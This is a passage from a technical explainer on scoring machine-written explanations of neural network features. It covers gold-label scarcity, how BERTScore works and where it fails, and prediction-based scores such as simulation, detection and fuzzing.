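# Evaluating natural-language explanations of neural features without gold human labels

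## What a feature explanation is and why trusted labels are scarce

A feature explanation is a text, often only a few words long, that describes what one internal part of a neural network responds to, such as "plural nouns" or "legal clauses". Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks work inside, use these explanations to understand networks whose parts nobody designed by hand. Language models now write nearly all of them because the networks have too many parts for people to label. These machine-written explanations are hard to check directly, since almost no feature has a known correct explanation to compare them with. Researchers therefore rely on scores that are easier to obtain, which makes it important to know what those scores measure.

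### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers, which its layers transform one after another. A neuron is one of the intermediate numbers that a layer computes. In their survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) count a neuron as having fired when this number, its activation, is positive. Anyone who can run the model can read the activation for any token of any text.

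Single neurons are hard to explain because many are polysemantic, meaning they fire on several kinds of input that seem unrelated. Researchers usually attribute this to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by encoding each concept as a combination of many neurons' activations.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train on the activity of the first in order to undo this mixing. In the standard version, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, take as their baseline, the model's activity at one token is a vector x, and the SAE computes

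z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c),  x̂ = Dz + b

Here E and D are matrices and b and c are vectors, all learned in training, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term is small when x̂ is close to x, and the second, with weight λ, pushes most entries of z to zero. Each entry of z is the activation of one "latent", and the matching column of D is the direction that latent adds to x̂. The list z is much longer than x, but only a few of its entries are active at once. In the SAEs used in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024), that number was below 60. Researchers hope that each latent stands for one concept, which would make it easier to describe than a neuron.

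A *feature* is any unit or direction inside a network whose activity one can measure on any input. Neurons and SAE latents both count.

### How an explanation gets written

The common recipe goes back to *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of an older model, GPT-2. Paulo and colleagues adapted the recipe to SAEs, and the numbers below are theirs.

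1. Run the network over a large body of text and record where the feature is active. They used 10 million tokens, in stretches of 256.
2. Pick excerpts in which the feature fires. The simplest choice is the top-activating examples, those with the highest activations. They showed 40 excerpts per feature, each 32 tokens long.
3. Mark the active tokens. EleutherAI, a research group that published an early version of this pipeline in July 2024, puts them in double angle brackets, as in "he was <<over the moon>> to find". Activation strengths can follow each excerpt.
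4. Ask a language model what the marked tokens have in common, and keep its short answer as the explanation.

One feature will serve as an example throughout. Leo Gao, one of the co-authors of the GPT-2 study, noticed a neuron that fires at the end of phrases such as "don't stop" or "can't stop". Suppose the rule is exactly this: the feature fires on "stop" when a negated auxiliary verb ("don't", "can't", "won't") stands directly before it, and nowhere else. The marked excerpts would then look something like "please don't <<stop>> the music" and "I can't <<stop>> laughing". A language model might come back with any of these:

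- **Exact:** "the word 'stop' in phrases such as 'don't stop' or 'can't stop'"
- **Too broad:** "the word 'stop'"
- **Exact, in other words:** "the commonest English verb for halting, directly after a negated auxiliary"

The marked excerpts don't rule out the broad answer, because every excerpt contains "stop" and none shows a "stop" on which the feature was inactive. This failure has occurred in practice. Gao and colleagues report that an explanation covering every "stop" scored highly for the original neuron.

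The explanation also depends on which excerpts are chosen in step 2. Paulo and colleagues found that top-activating examples alone tend to give concise, specific explanations that fit those examples but miss the weaker activations. Excerpts from the whole range of activation strengths cover more of the feature's behaviour, but the resulting explanation is sometimes too broad to be informative. Two people can therefore follow the same procedure on the same feature and get different explanations. Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features and their explanations, has an example from the model Llama 3.1 8B. One language model described a feature as "sentences that explain the purpose of a document", and another described it as "explanatory or instructional text that introduces, explains, or guides readers". These may be two wordings of one idea, or the second may be looser than the first,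 and reading them is not enough to tell which.

### Why gold labels are scarce

A *reference explanation* is the text that a new explanation is compared against, whether a person or a model wrote it. A *gold label* is a reference that people trust as correct, usually because people wrote and checked it. One reason gold labels are scarce is that there are far more features than people have labeled. Lin (2025), in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, counted over 60 million features and over 50 million explanations on the site. People submitted only a little over 10,000 of those explanations, or about one per 6,000 features, through a game in which players described neurons of GPT-2 Small, and being submitted in a game does not make an explanation a gold label. Expert labels for sparse autoencoder (SAE) features are even rarer. The largest public set that McCann (2026) could find, in *Descriptive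 Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, covers 722 features from two small models, while a modern SAE has between a hundred thousand and ten million features.

Collecting human labels for every feature in a large SAE would be expensive. The best-known crowd labels come from *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), which introduced MILAN, a program that labels neurons in image networks. Three crowd workers described each of about 20,000 neurons, at 8 cents and roughly 30 seconds a label, for a total of about 4,800 dollars. At the same rate, three labels for each of the 16 million latents in the SAE that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 would cost 3.8 million dollars and take 400,000 hours of work. Paulo and colleagues put machine-written explanations at about 200 dollars per million features, so explaining each latent in that SAE once would cost around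 3,200 dollars.

A large laboratory could afford 3.8 million dollars, but the harder problem is that people describe the same feature differently. The MILAN workers' labels for the same neuron had an average BERTScore of only 0.17 to 0.27, depending on the network. BERTScore measures text similarity, and identical texts score 1. The three labels for one neuron were "whiskers of animals and flowers", "items with many thin lines in a row" and "lines radiating out from a common nucleus", and none of them looks wrong. The low averages reflect differences in both wording and content, which can't be separated using the score alone.

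People agree much more when they only have to rate an existing explanation. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two annotators independently judged whether explanations of 40 SAE features were plausible. Their pass-or-fail decisions matched on 92.5% of the features, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.826 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect). This suggests the raters are reliable, but plausibility is a weaker standard than correctness. For example, anyone who saw only the marked "stop" excerpts would find "the word 'stop'" plausible.

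Even experts with plenty of time have this difficulty. McCann found only 235 different labels among the 722 expert-labelled features, and 101 features were labelled "plural nouns". Such a label can be true of a feature without distinguishing it from the 100 others that share it. The experts also added notes to 70 features, and 39 of those notes contain hedges such as "mostly" or "mainly".

Some features have no single short description. SAEs were meant to deal with polysemantic neurons, but *SAGE* (2025), which introduces a method for explaining SAE features, still has to allow for latents that respond to several distinct patterns. OpenAI's summary of the GPT-2 work adds that a neuron might represent a concept that people do not understand or have no word for. An annotator who must describe such a feature in one sentence will still produce a label that looks like any other.

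No amount of annotation can make up for the lack of an independent record of what a feature means. The label "dog" on a photograph refers to an animal that was there, but an SAE's training objective rewards only accurate reconstruction and sparsity, and no one ever assigns a meaning to a latent. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) notes that with unsupervised SAEs one does not know beforehand what concept a feature corresponds to, "if anything". Researchers do have a record of the feature's activations, which they can extend to as much text as they like. An explanation summarizes that record, and more than one summary may fit. The "stop" feature has a gold label only because the example stipulates its rule.

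### What stands in for a gold label

Feldhus and Kopf call for a benchmark of components with agreed "gold" descriptions. Until one exists, researchers use four kinds of substitute, and each is evidence of something different.

- **Class names of output neurons.** The last layer of an image classifier has one neuron per class, and training pushes the "tabby cat" neuron to fire on tabby cats. The class name is good evidence of what the training aimed at. It is weaker evidence of what the neuron picks up, which could include the sofa under the cat.
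- **Crowd annotations.** A MILAN label is evidence of what an untrained person sees in the 15 images that activate a neuron most. It covers nothing outside those images, and *CoSy* (2024), which proposes another way to evaluate neuron explanations, points out that the need for such a hand-labelled set limits MILAN on tasks beyond it.
- **Machine-written labels.** Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, took explanations from Neuronpedia, had a language model filter them for quality, and named the strictest selections "gold". They then counted how often new explanations agreed with these. Agreement is evidence that two methods describe a feature alike. If both called the example feature "the word 'stop'", they would agree and both be wrong. Meng and colleagues themselves say that their references are not established ground truth.
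- **Planted functions.** An experimenter can build a feature to do a known job. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* comes close to this with SAEs whose features each correspond to a concept fixed in advance. The intended concept is then known, which is as near to a true gold label as anyone gets. The catch is that a method may do well on tidy, purpose-built features and badly on the ones a network learns by itself.

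### Resemblance, prediction and usefulness

Because references are this uneven, it helps to ask separately whether an explanation resembles a reference, whether it predicts when the feature fires, and whether it is useful to anyone.

The three versions of the "stop" explanation show how the answers can differ. If the exact version is the reference, the broad version consists entirely of words from it, while the reworded version shares almost none, so a comparison based on wording could favour the broad version. Prediction needs no reference text. A reader, usually a language model, uses the explanation to predict where the feature fires, and those predictions are checked against the activations. The exact and reworded versions should do equally well, provided the reader understands grammar. The broad version will lead the reader to mark too many tokens, but the test will reveal this error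 only if it includes sentences like "the bus stop is closed".

Usefulness needs more care, since the word covers three different things.

The first sense is helping someone predict the feature on new inputs. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), three annotators each read explanations of 50 features and picked which of two similar texts activates each feature. With the best method's explanations, they got an average of 43.67 out of 50 right, compared with 25 expected from guessing. This sense overlaps with the predictive scores, which replace the person with a language model and the new inputs with a sample of texts.

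The second is helping someone predict the effect of changing the feature. Researchers can switch a feature on or off by hand and watch what the model writes. An explanation of what activates a feature may not help with this prediction. For example, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features* describes a feature that makes the model produce words to do with reputation but has no simple description in terms of inputs. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) separately tests the claim that a neuron activates on all and only the inputs that refer to a concept and the claim that it plays a causal part in how the model handles the concept. Someone who had the exact explanation of the "stop" feature might still not know what the model would write if the feature were forced on in the middle of a recipe.

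The third is helping someone complete a task. The MILAN researchers used their descriptions to find neurons sensitive to human faces in models trained on images with the faces blurred. They also found neurons that responded to misleading text in images, and deleting those neurons made a classifier more robust. How good an explanation has to be depends on the task. The label "the word 'stop'" is good enough for someone collecting every feature related to stopping, but it would mislead someone who needs a feature that fires on every "stop", because this feature misses most of them.

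## How BERTScore and other text-similarity measures work, and what they miss

A text-similarity measure takes two texts and returns a number for how alike they are. A researcher can use one to score a feature explanation against a reference text without running the network that contains the feature. The oldest measures count shared words. BERTScore and sentence-embedding similarity compare vectors that a language model computes from the texts. An LLM judge is a language model that reads both texts and rates how well they agree.

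### Counting shared words

BLEU, long the most common measure in machine translation, compares n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. It calculates the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference, usually for n from 1 to 4. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the result for very short candidates. ROUGE, which comes from summarization, usually calculates the share of the reference's n-grams that occur in the candidate instead. METEOR matches single words and also accepts shared stems, synonyms and listed paraphrases, so "running" can match "run".

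These measures need almost no compute, but they penalize correct paraphrases. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, give an example in which the reference is "people like foreign cars". BLEU and METEOR both score "people like visiting places abroad" above the paraphrase "consumers prefer imported cars". *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak* (2025) gives a similar example in which the reference is "The cat sat on a mat", and word-overlap measures typically rate "The mat sat on a cat" above "My cat sat on a rug". The reworded explanation of the "stop" feature would score poorly for the same reason.

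### How BERTScore works

BERTScore compares *contextual embeddings* instead of looking for exact word matches. A pretrained language model such as BERT (the encoder) reads a whole sentence and produces one vector per token. Each vector depends on the surrounding words, so "stop" in "bus stop" gets a different vector from "stop" in "don't stop".

1. Run the encoder on the reference, with tokens x₁ … x_k, and separately on the candidate, with tokens y₁ … y_l. Take the vectors from one layer and scale each to length 1. Zhang and colleagues picked the layer for each encoder by checking which one agreed best with human ratings of translations.
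2. Compute the cosine between every reference token and every candidate token. For vectors of length 1 this is the inner product x_i·y_j. The result is a matrix with k rows and l columns.
3. Match greedily: each token takes its most similar token in the other text, even if another token has already taken the same partner.
4. Average the matches.

The average over reference tokens is recall, and the average over candidate tokens is precision:

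R = (1/k) Σᵢ maxⱼ xᵢ·yⱼ

P = (1/l) Σⱼ maxᵢ xᵢ·yⱼ

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Recall falls when the reference contains something the candidate lacks, and precision falls when the candidate adds something. Zhang and colleagues recommend F1, which combines the two, for general use.

Suppose the reference explanation for the example feature is "stop after a negation", and a language model generates "stop without negation", which is the opposite rule. The table below shows invented cosine similarities between reference tokens (rows) and candidate tokens (columns), with each word counted as one token.

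| | stop | without | negation | Row maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **stop** | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| **after** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| **a** | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| **negation** | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| **Column maximum** | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.96 | |

The two occurrences of "stop" have a similarity of only 0.97 because the words around them differ. Recall is (0.97 + 0.91 + 0.88 + 0.96) / 4 = 0.930, precision is (0.97 + 0.91 + 0.96) / 3 = 0.947, and F1 is 0.938.

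An optional step gives rare words more weight. The weight of a token w is its inverse document frequency (idf), the negative logarithm of the share of reference texts that contain it:

idf(w) = −log( (number of references containing w) / M )

where M is the number of references. Weighted recall is then Σ idf(xᵢ) maxⱼ xᵢ·yⱼ divided by Σ idf(xᵢ). Among 1,000 references, a word that occurs in half of them weighs about 0.7 and a word that occurs in one weighs about 6.9. For feature explanations this could help or hurt. Filler such as "the word" or "references to" would count for less, but so would "not", "only" and "after" if many references contain them. Zhang and colleagues found that weighting clearly helped on image captions and made little consistent difference on translations, and they left it off in most of their experiments.

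### Why raw scores crowd together, and what rescaling does

Even unrelated texts can get a high BERTScore, so an F1 of 0.938 does not necessarily mean a near-perfect match. Cosine similarity can range from −1 to 1, but in practice BERTScore uses only a small part of that range. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because of the geometry that encoders learn, in which even unrelated tokens can have vectors pointing in similar directions. Greedy matching then raises the lowest scores, because each token counts only its best match, and averaging over tokens shrinks the remaining differences.

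To make scores readable, Zhang and colleagues measured the floor. For each language and encoder they paired random sentences from Common Crawl, a huge collection of web text, until they had a million pairs, and took the average BERTScore of those pairs as the baseline b. The rescaled score is

(s − b) / (1 − b)

so a typical random pair lands near 0 and an identical pair at 1.

The PyPI page for the official BERTScore software, *PyTorch implementation of BERT score*, gives an example whose F1 is 0.959 before rescaling and 0.759 after. These scores imply a baseline of about 0.83 for the encoder used, RoBERTa-large, which is the default for English. With that baseline, the invented example's score becomes (0.938 − 0.83) / 0.17 = 0.64. Raw scores for random and identical sentence pairs differ by only about 0.17, so a raw difference of 0.01 becomes about 0.06 after rescaling.

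Rescaling is linear, so it never changes which of two explanations scores higher. The opposite rule still gets 0.64. The zero point may also be wrong for feature explanations. Most are short noun phrases, and many start with the same few words, so explanations of two unrelated features probably resemble each other more than two random web sentences do. The average score between explanations of different features would be a better zero point.

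A published BERTScore is therefore hard to interpret without its settings. A score of 0.84 is barely above chance if raw and very high if rescaled. The MILAN workers' average of 0.17 to 0.27 for labels of the same neuron must already be rescaled, since raw scores hardly ever fall that low. With a baseline of 0.83, the raw figures would be 0.86 to 0.88. The BERTScore page on PyPI asks users to publish the code that the software prints with each result, which records the encoder, layer, weighting, version and any rescaling.

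### Sentence embeddings and LLM judges

Sentence-embedding similarity reduces each text to a single vector. As *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) describes it, an encoder produces token vectors, a pooling step (often a plain average) merges them into one, and the score is the cosine between the two texts' pooled vectors. Some encoders have extra training for this purpose, such as Sentence-BERT, which was trained on pairs of sentences that people had labelled as agreeing, contradicting or neither.

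An LLM judge takes instructions, so a researcher can ask it directly whether two explanations pick out the same tokens, which none of the other measures allows. But its score also depends on how the researcher words the question.

| Measure | What it compares | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR | Shared words and word sequences | Almost none | Marks down a correct paraphrase |
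| BERTScore | Each token's vector with its best match | A small encoder, run once per text | Takes off little for one decisive word |
| Sentence embeddings | One vector per text | As for BERTScore, with less to store | The same, with no sign of which word differed |
| LLM judge | Both texts, under an instruction | One call to a large model per pair | Varies with the instruction, and may reward length |

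### Errors that matter in a feature explanation

A single word can reverse an explanation, and simple arithmetic shows how little BERTScore may take off for it. Suppose the reference and the candidate each have n tokens, and all of them match perfectly except one pair with cosine c. Precision, recall and F1 are then all equal to

1 − (1 − c)/n

With ten tokens and c = 0.9 (again invented), this is 0.99, or 0.94 after rescaling. In practice it would be slightly lower, because the changed word also shifts its neighbours' vectors. A correct explanation in different words, whose ten tokens each have a best match of 0.92, scores 0.92, or 0.53 after rescaling, which is lower than the wrong explanation's score. In general, one wrong word lowers the score less than a paraphrase does whenever the word's shortfall from a similarity of 1, divided by the number of tokens, is smaller than the paraphrase's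 average shortfall per token.

Word order is a related problem. "'stop' after 'don't'" and "'don't' after 'stop'" contain the same words, so only the contextual part of the vectors can separate the two texts.

BERTScore penalizes an explanation for leaving out a condition, but its F1 doesn't show whether an explanation is too broad or too narrow. Against the exact reference, the broad explanation "the word 'stop'" has high precision, because all its tokens match well, and lower recall, because the reference's tokens about negation don't. Swapping the two texts swaps precision and recall and leaves F1 unchanged, so an explanation that is too narrow in the mirror-image case gets the same F1. Yet the broad explanation leads a reader to mark "bus stop", while the narrow one leads a reader to miss real activations. Reporting precision and recall separately helps only a little, because a longer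 text can have a wider scope. For example, "'stop', 'halt' or 'quit' after a negation" adds words and covers more tokens.

Near-synonyms can hide a change in scope. Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues (2025) give the example of "automobile" and "vehicle" in *JUDGEBERT*, a study of simplified insurance contracts. The words are interchangeable in ordinary speech, but in Quebec law a bicycle is a vehicle and not an automobile. If a feature fires on "car" and "truck" but not on "bicycle", whether its explanation is right depends on which of the two words it uses.

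BERTScore gives a correct explanation partial credit at best if its wording differs from the reference. In "the most common English verb for halting, directly after a negated auxiliary", the token "halting" may match "stop" quite well, but "most", "common", "English" and "verb" have no close match in the reference and lower precision. A capable LLM judge could work out that the verb described is "stop", whereas BERTScore has no reasoning step.

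These improvements don't help when the reference is wrong, because a similarity score depends only on the two texts, not on the feature's activations. If the reference for the example feature were "the word 'stop'", a copy of that phrase would score 1 and the correct explanation would score less. A better encoder or judge could learn to notice a missing "not", but with a wrong reference, a measure that detected every difference in meaning would penalize the correct explanation even more reliably. A vague reference such as "plural nouns" causes a milder version of this problem, because an equally vague explanation gets the maximum score.

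### What speaks for similarity measures

The first argument for BERTScore is that it tolerates paraphrase, though imperfectly. Zhang and colleagues tested it on word-swapped sentence pairs, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". They measured how well each score separated true paraphrases from false ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The F1 version of BERTScore scored 0.685, compared with 0.527 for BLEU and 0.536 for a version of ROUGE. The gap with BLEU was smaller on ordinary question pairs, where BERTScore scored 0.761 and BLEU 0.707.

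BERTScore also did well at ranking translation systems. Zhang and colleagues averaged each system's scores over a whole test set and correlated the averages with human judgments. For translation into English, the correlation was at least 0.988 for six of seven source languages, and higher than BLEU's each time. For Turkish, which had only five systems, BERTScore's correlation was 0.499 and BLEU's was 0.657. BERTScore did much less well on single sentences, where its rank correlation with human ratings ranged from 0.264 to 0.550, compared with 0.145 to 0.415 for BLEU. The average score over thousands of explanations could therefore be informative about the method that produced them, even if the score of any one explanation is not.

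Image captions are closer in length to feature explanations, and for captions the choice between precision, recall and F1 made a large difference. Across twelve captioning systems, recall correlated with human judgments at 0.888, F1 at 0.322 and precision at −0.105. Twelve systems is a small sample, but the result suggests that the recommendation to use F1, which comes from translation, may not hold for feature explanations.

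BERTScore is also fast. Zhang and colleagues scored a test set of 2,998 sentences in 15.6 seconds on a single consumer graphics card, compared with 5.4 seconds for BLEU. The scores are repeatable too, because the same encoder, layer and software version should return the same number next year, while a company can change or withdraw the model behind an LLM judge. And because BERTScore needs only two texts, anyone can use it to compare explanations of a model whose weights are secret, or to check whether two explanations with different scores on another test differ much in wording.

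### Early tests on translations

The linguistic tests of BERTScore used translations, legal clauses, medical conclusions and stories, not feature explanations. How well their results apply to feature explanations depends on how much those texts resemble a short description of a feature.

The first detailed tests date from 2021. In *Global Explainability of BERT-Based Evaluation Metrics by Disentangling along Linguistic Factors*, Kaster, Zhao and Eger (2021) examined what determines the scores. For each pair of sentences, they measured similarity in meaning (from human ratings), grammatical structure, word forms and vocabulary, then fitted a linear regression to predict the metric's score from these four factors. They put all variables on a common scale, so the regression weights are comparable.

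| Weight of | BERTScore, translations | BERTScore, simple English pairs | Sentence-BERT, translations | Sentence-BERT, simple English pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Meaning | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.73 |

BERTScore depended much more on shared vocabulary than on meaning, while Sentence-BERT depended much more on meaning. The gap may be somewhat overstated, since human ratings measure meaning with noise, which lowers its regression weight. But Kaster and colleagues also ran a direct test with 1,452 sentences. They compared a translator's free paraphrase of each sentence with a false match made by shuffling the original's nouns, so that "Shark injures 13-year-old on lobster dive in California" became a sentence about a "dive lobster". The metrics scored the shuffled versions clearly higher. On 100 harder word-swap cases, where the true and false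 paraphrases both shared most of their words with the original, the metrics scored the true one higher on average, though BERTScore did so by a smaller margin than Sentence-BERT.

Hanna and Bojar (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore*, sorted the failures by type of error. They gave BERTScore a reference, a second correct translation and one or two faulty ones, and counted a success when the correct translation outscored every faulty one. BERTScore succeeded 75.5% of the time overall, and BLEU 36.2%. BERTScore's success rate was 100% for ambiguous words, where a mistake usually changes a content word, and 42.9% for function words, the small grammatical words such as "after" and "not". Random scoring would succeed about 38% of the time, so BERTScore did little better than chance on function words. Some categories held only a handful of sentences, so their exact percentages are unreliable.

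In another of their experiments, each item had a faulty machine translation, a version of it that a person had corrected, and an independent human translation. With the independent translation as the reference, BERTScore picked the correct candidate at least 97% of the time for every type of error. With the corrected version as the reference, the faulty text shared its wording and style, and accuracy fell to 50% or less for every type except untranslated words. Similarly, if a reference explanation came from the same language model or the same prompt as one of the candidates, that candidate would have an advantage unrelated to the feature.

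Hanna and Bojar found that style affects absolute scores too. Pairs of correct but independent translations averaged 0.587 after rescaling, while sentences with five uncorrected grammatical errors averaged 0.812 against a corrected version of the same sentence.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer encoders have not removed the problem. Baral (2026), in *LexFlip*, made 373 small edits to sentences from Quebec statutes, in French, each of which changes the legal effect while keeping about 93% of the tokens. "Must" becomes "may", "all" becomes "certain", "before" becomes "after". For each measure Baral computed

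margin = (identical − edited) / (identical − unrelated)

where each term is the average score of a sentence against itself, against its edited version, or against an unrelated sentence. A margin of 1 means that the measure treats the edited sentence as unrelated, and a margin of 0 means that the edit cost nothing.

| Measure | Margin |
|---|---|
| BERTScore (three versions) | 0.022–0.035 |
| Sentence embeddings (four encoders) | 0.024–0.039 |
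| Shared-word fraction | 0.079 |
| LLM judge | 0.370 |
| Entailment in both directions | 0.670 |

All the BERTScore and embedding measures always ranked the identical sentence above the edited one, but only by a small margin. The margin already accounts for each measure's own range, so rescaling wouldn't change it. The problem is probably smaller for feature explanations than for statutes, because one changed word counts for more in a six-word phrase than in a long legal sentence, as the 1/n in the formula above implies.

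The best performer was a natural language inference model, which estimates whether one sentence follows from another. Baral ran it in both directions and kept the lower score. For feature explanations, entailment in only one direction would show which of two explanations is broader, since "this is the word 'stop' after a negation" implies "this is the word 'stop'", but not the reverse. Baral cautions that training data for such models is full of negations and swapped quantifiers, so the model may have been responding to a kind of edit it saw in training. The study also had no control with harmless rewordings, so it doesn't show how often the model would reject a good paraphrase.

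The LLM judge did far better than BERTScore but still gave reversed clauses an average of 6.69 out of 10. Its margin depended heavily on the instruction, rising from 0.421 to 0.687 when Baral replaced the detailed scoring rubric with a bare request. Repeating a run changed the margin by only 0.002. The judge's scores also depended more on how serious a change was than on whether there was one. It gave 4.72 when "must" became "may" and 8.02 when "may" became "must". A judge of feature explanations could likewise give a high score despite a difference that it treats as minor but that changes which tokens the explanation predicts will activate the feature.

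*MedMeta* (2026) tested longer texts by having six language models write conclusions for medical meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. The models worked from memory, from the proper evidence, or from a negated version of that evidence. Average BERTScores ranged only from 0.830 to 0.855, and for five of the six models, conclusions from negated evidence scored at least as high as those from the proper evidence. If these are raw scores from the default English encoder, they all lie within 0.03 of the random-sentence baseline, which left almost no range for distinguishing good conclusions from bad ones.

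Generic text can also get credit from these measures. *What Are We Actually Decoding?* (2026), a study of systems that turn brain recordings into text, reports that fixed sentences produced without using the recording still got non-trivial BERTScores, partly because common phrases overlap with almost any reference. A feature explanation such as "common words in English sentences" might get a non-trivial score for the same reason.

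Comparing LLM judges' scores with BERTScore on the same texts reveals a different weakness in the judges. *What Comes Next?* (Hyeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduced Omni-StoryBench, a benchmark in which 32 systems continue illustrated children's stories. The systems built on the largest models led by a wide margin when three LLM judges scored the text, but only by a small one under BERTScore. The original pages average 107 characters, while those systems wrote more than 200. Hyeon and colleagues conclude that the judges rewarded plausible extra detail that doesn't suit a children's book.

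That may be right, but the small BERTScore gap is weak evidence for it. BERTScore differences are small on almost any texts, so we would expect a modest lead whether or not the extra detail hurt. The narrow range also affects the overall ranking. Hyeon and colleagues multiply BERTScore by ten and average it with six other scores at equal weight. Multiplying by ten doesn't widen the spread relative to the scale, so judge scores that vary widely will determine most of the order between systems.

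## Scoring an explanation by predicting when the feature fires

A predictive score compares a reader's predictions of where a feature fires with the feature's recorded activations, so it needs no reference text. The reader sees the explanation but not the activations. Because there are thousands of features to test, the reader is nearly always a language model, called the scorer.

### Simulation

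The oldest of these scores is simulation, which OpenAI introduced in its 2023 study of GPT-2's neurons.

1. Choose excerpts of text and record the feature's activation at every token.
2. Give the scorer the explanation and the bare excerpts, and have it predict an activation for every token.
3. Compute the Pearson correlation between the predicted and the true activations.

If a_t is the true activation at token t, s_t is the predicted one, and ā and s̄ are their averages over the tokens of all excerpts pooled together, the score is

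r = Σ(a_t − ā)(s_t − s̄) / √( Σ(a_t − ā)² · Σ(s_t − s̄)² )

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the activations, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The scale of the predictions doesn't matter, so a scorer that predicts 1 wherever the true value is 5, and 2 wherever it is 10, still gets a score of 1.

The score depends heavily on which excerpts are used. Paulo and colleagues say the usual sample mixes the excerpts with the highest activations with excerpts drawn at random. They acknowledge that the extra top excerpts bias the score, but a purely random sample would need hundreds of excerpts per feature to give a stable result, and simulation takes a lot of compute. A less compute-intensive version predicts all tokens in one pass, but it needs the probabilities that the scorer assigns to tokens in its prompt, and the companies that sell access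 to the best closed models don't release these. Without them, the scorer has to generate the predictions token by token, which takes about 500,000 input tokens for 100 excerpts.

Simulation also works on images. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) uses SigLIP, a model that rates how well a text fits an image, to simulate neurons in vision models. Explanations from several earlier methods, including MILAN, did poorly on this test.

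### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues argue that predicting exact activation strengths is mostly wasted effort for SAE latents. A latent is zero on nearly every token, so predicting only whether it is zero or its usual nonzero value would capture most of the variation. They therefore treat an explanation as a yes-or-no classifier of whether the latent fires.

In detection, the scorer receives the explanation and five shuffled texts, and labels each text 1 if it predicts that the text will activate the feature and 0 otherwise. The score is the share of correct labels. When Paulo and colleagues compared ways of writing explanations, they used 100 activating and 100 non-activating texts per feature. They drew the activating texts equally from each tenth of the activation range, so that weak activations counted as much as strong ones.

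In fuzzing, every text has some tokens marked, and the scorer judges whether all of them fit the explanation. EleutherAI's early version of the test used 70 activating excerpts per feature, with the active tokens marked in 50 and randomly chosen inactive tokens marked in the other 20. Plain accuracy is misleading when the groups are this uneven, because a scorer that always answers "correct" is right 71% of the time. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on the two groups, gives that scorer 50%.

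Paulo and colleagues also tested two scores that don't need yes-or-no answers. Embedding scoring ranks the texts by their sentence-embedding similarity to the explanation. Surprisal scoring ranks each text x by how much the explanation z helps a language model predict it:

log p(x | z) − log p(x | z₀)

where z₀ is the fixed phrase "Various unrelated sentences." For both scores, the final number is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen activating text ranks above a randomly chosen non-activating one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

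The table gives the costs for 100 texts per feature, with Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer for every method except embeddings. The last column is the rank correlation with simulation, which Paulo and colleagues measured on 800 explanations.

| Score | What the scorer predicts | Dollars per 100,000 features | Correlation with simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | A number for every token | 3,600–18,700 | 1 |
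| Fuzzing | Whether marked tokens fit | 676 | 0.75 |
| Detection | Whether a text activates the feature | 588 | 0.44 |
| Embedding | Nothing; texts are ranked by similarity | 50 | 0.28 |
| Surprisal | The text itself | Not given | 0.15 |

Fuzzing is closest to simulation because both depend on finding the right tokens, while detection depends more on recognising the right kind of text. For example, one latent fired on "is" in sentences such as "This is needed because Magento", and its explanation was "Verbs that link a subject to additional information". The explanation scored 0.90 on fuzzing, since the scorer could recognise that a marked "is" fitted. It scored 0.43 on detection, because nearly every English sentence contains a linking verb and the scorer couldn't tell which ones activated the latent. The explanation of another latent, which fires on parts of web addresses, scored 0.97 on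 fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation, because the scorer could recognise a marked address but couldn't predict which part of an unmarked one was active.

These disagreements are useful to examine feature by feature. They also mean that an explanation's score of 0.9 is hard to interpret unless one knows which test produced it.

### Recall, precision and the choice of negatives

The "stop" feature shows how much a predictive score depends on the texts in the test. Suppose a detection test of the broad explanation, "the word 'stop'", uses 10 activating texts and 10 random texts that don't contain "stop". The scorer accepts every activating text and rejects every random one, so the explanation gets a perfect score even though it leaves out the negated auxiliary.

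Close negatives are inputs that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature, such as "the bus stop is closed" in this example. When 10 of them replace the random texts, the scorer predicts that the feature fires on all 20 texts and is wrong on the 10 close negatives.

Two quantities separate the possible errors. Recall is the share of activating texts that the scorer accepts, and precision is the share of accepted texts that really activate the feature. Balanced accuracy averages recall with the share of non-activating texts that the scorer rejects:

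balanced accuracy = ½ (accepted activating / all activating + rejected non-activating / all non-activating)

The broad explanation scores ½ (10/10 + 10/10) = 1.0 with random negatives and ½ (10/10 + 0/10) = 0.5 with close ones. EleutherAI also describes the opposite error, an explanation that is too narrow because it mentions only "don't". If 6 of the 10 activating texts contain "don't" and the rest contain "can't" or "won't", the three explanations compare as follows.

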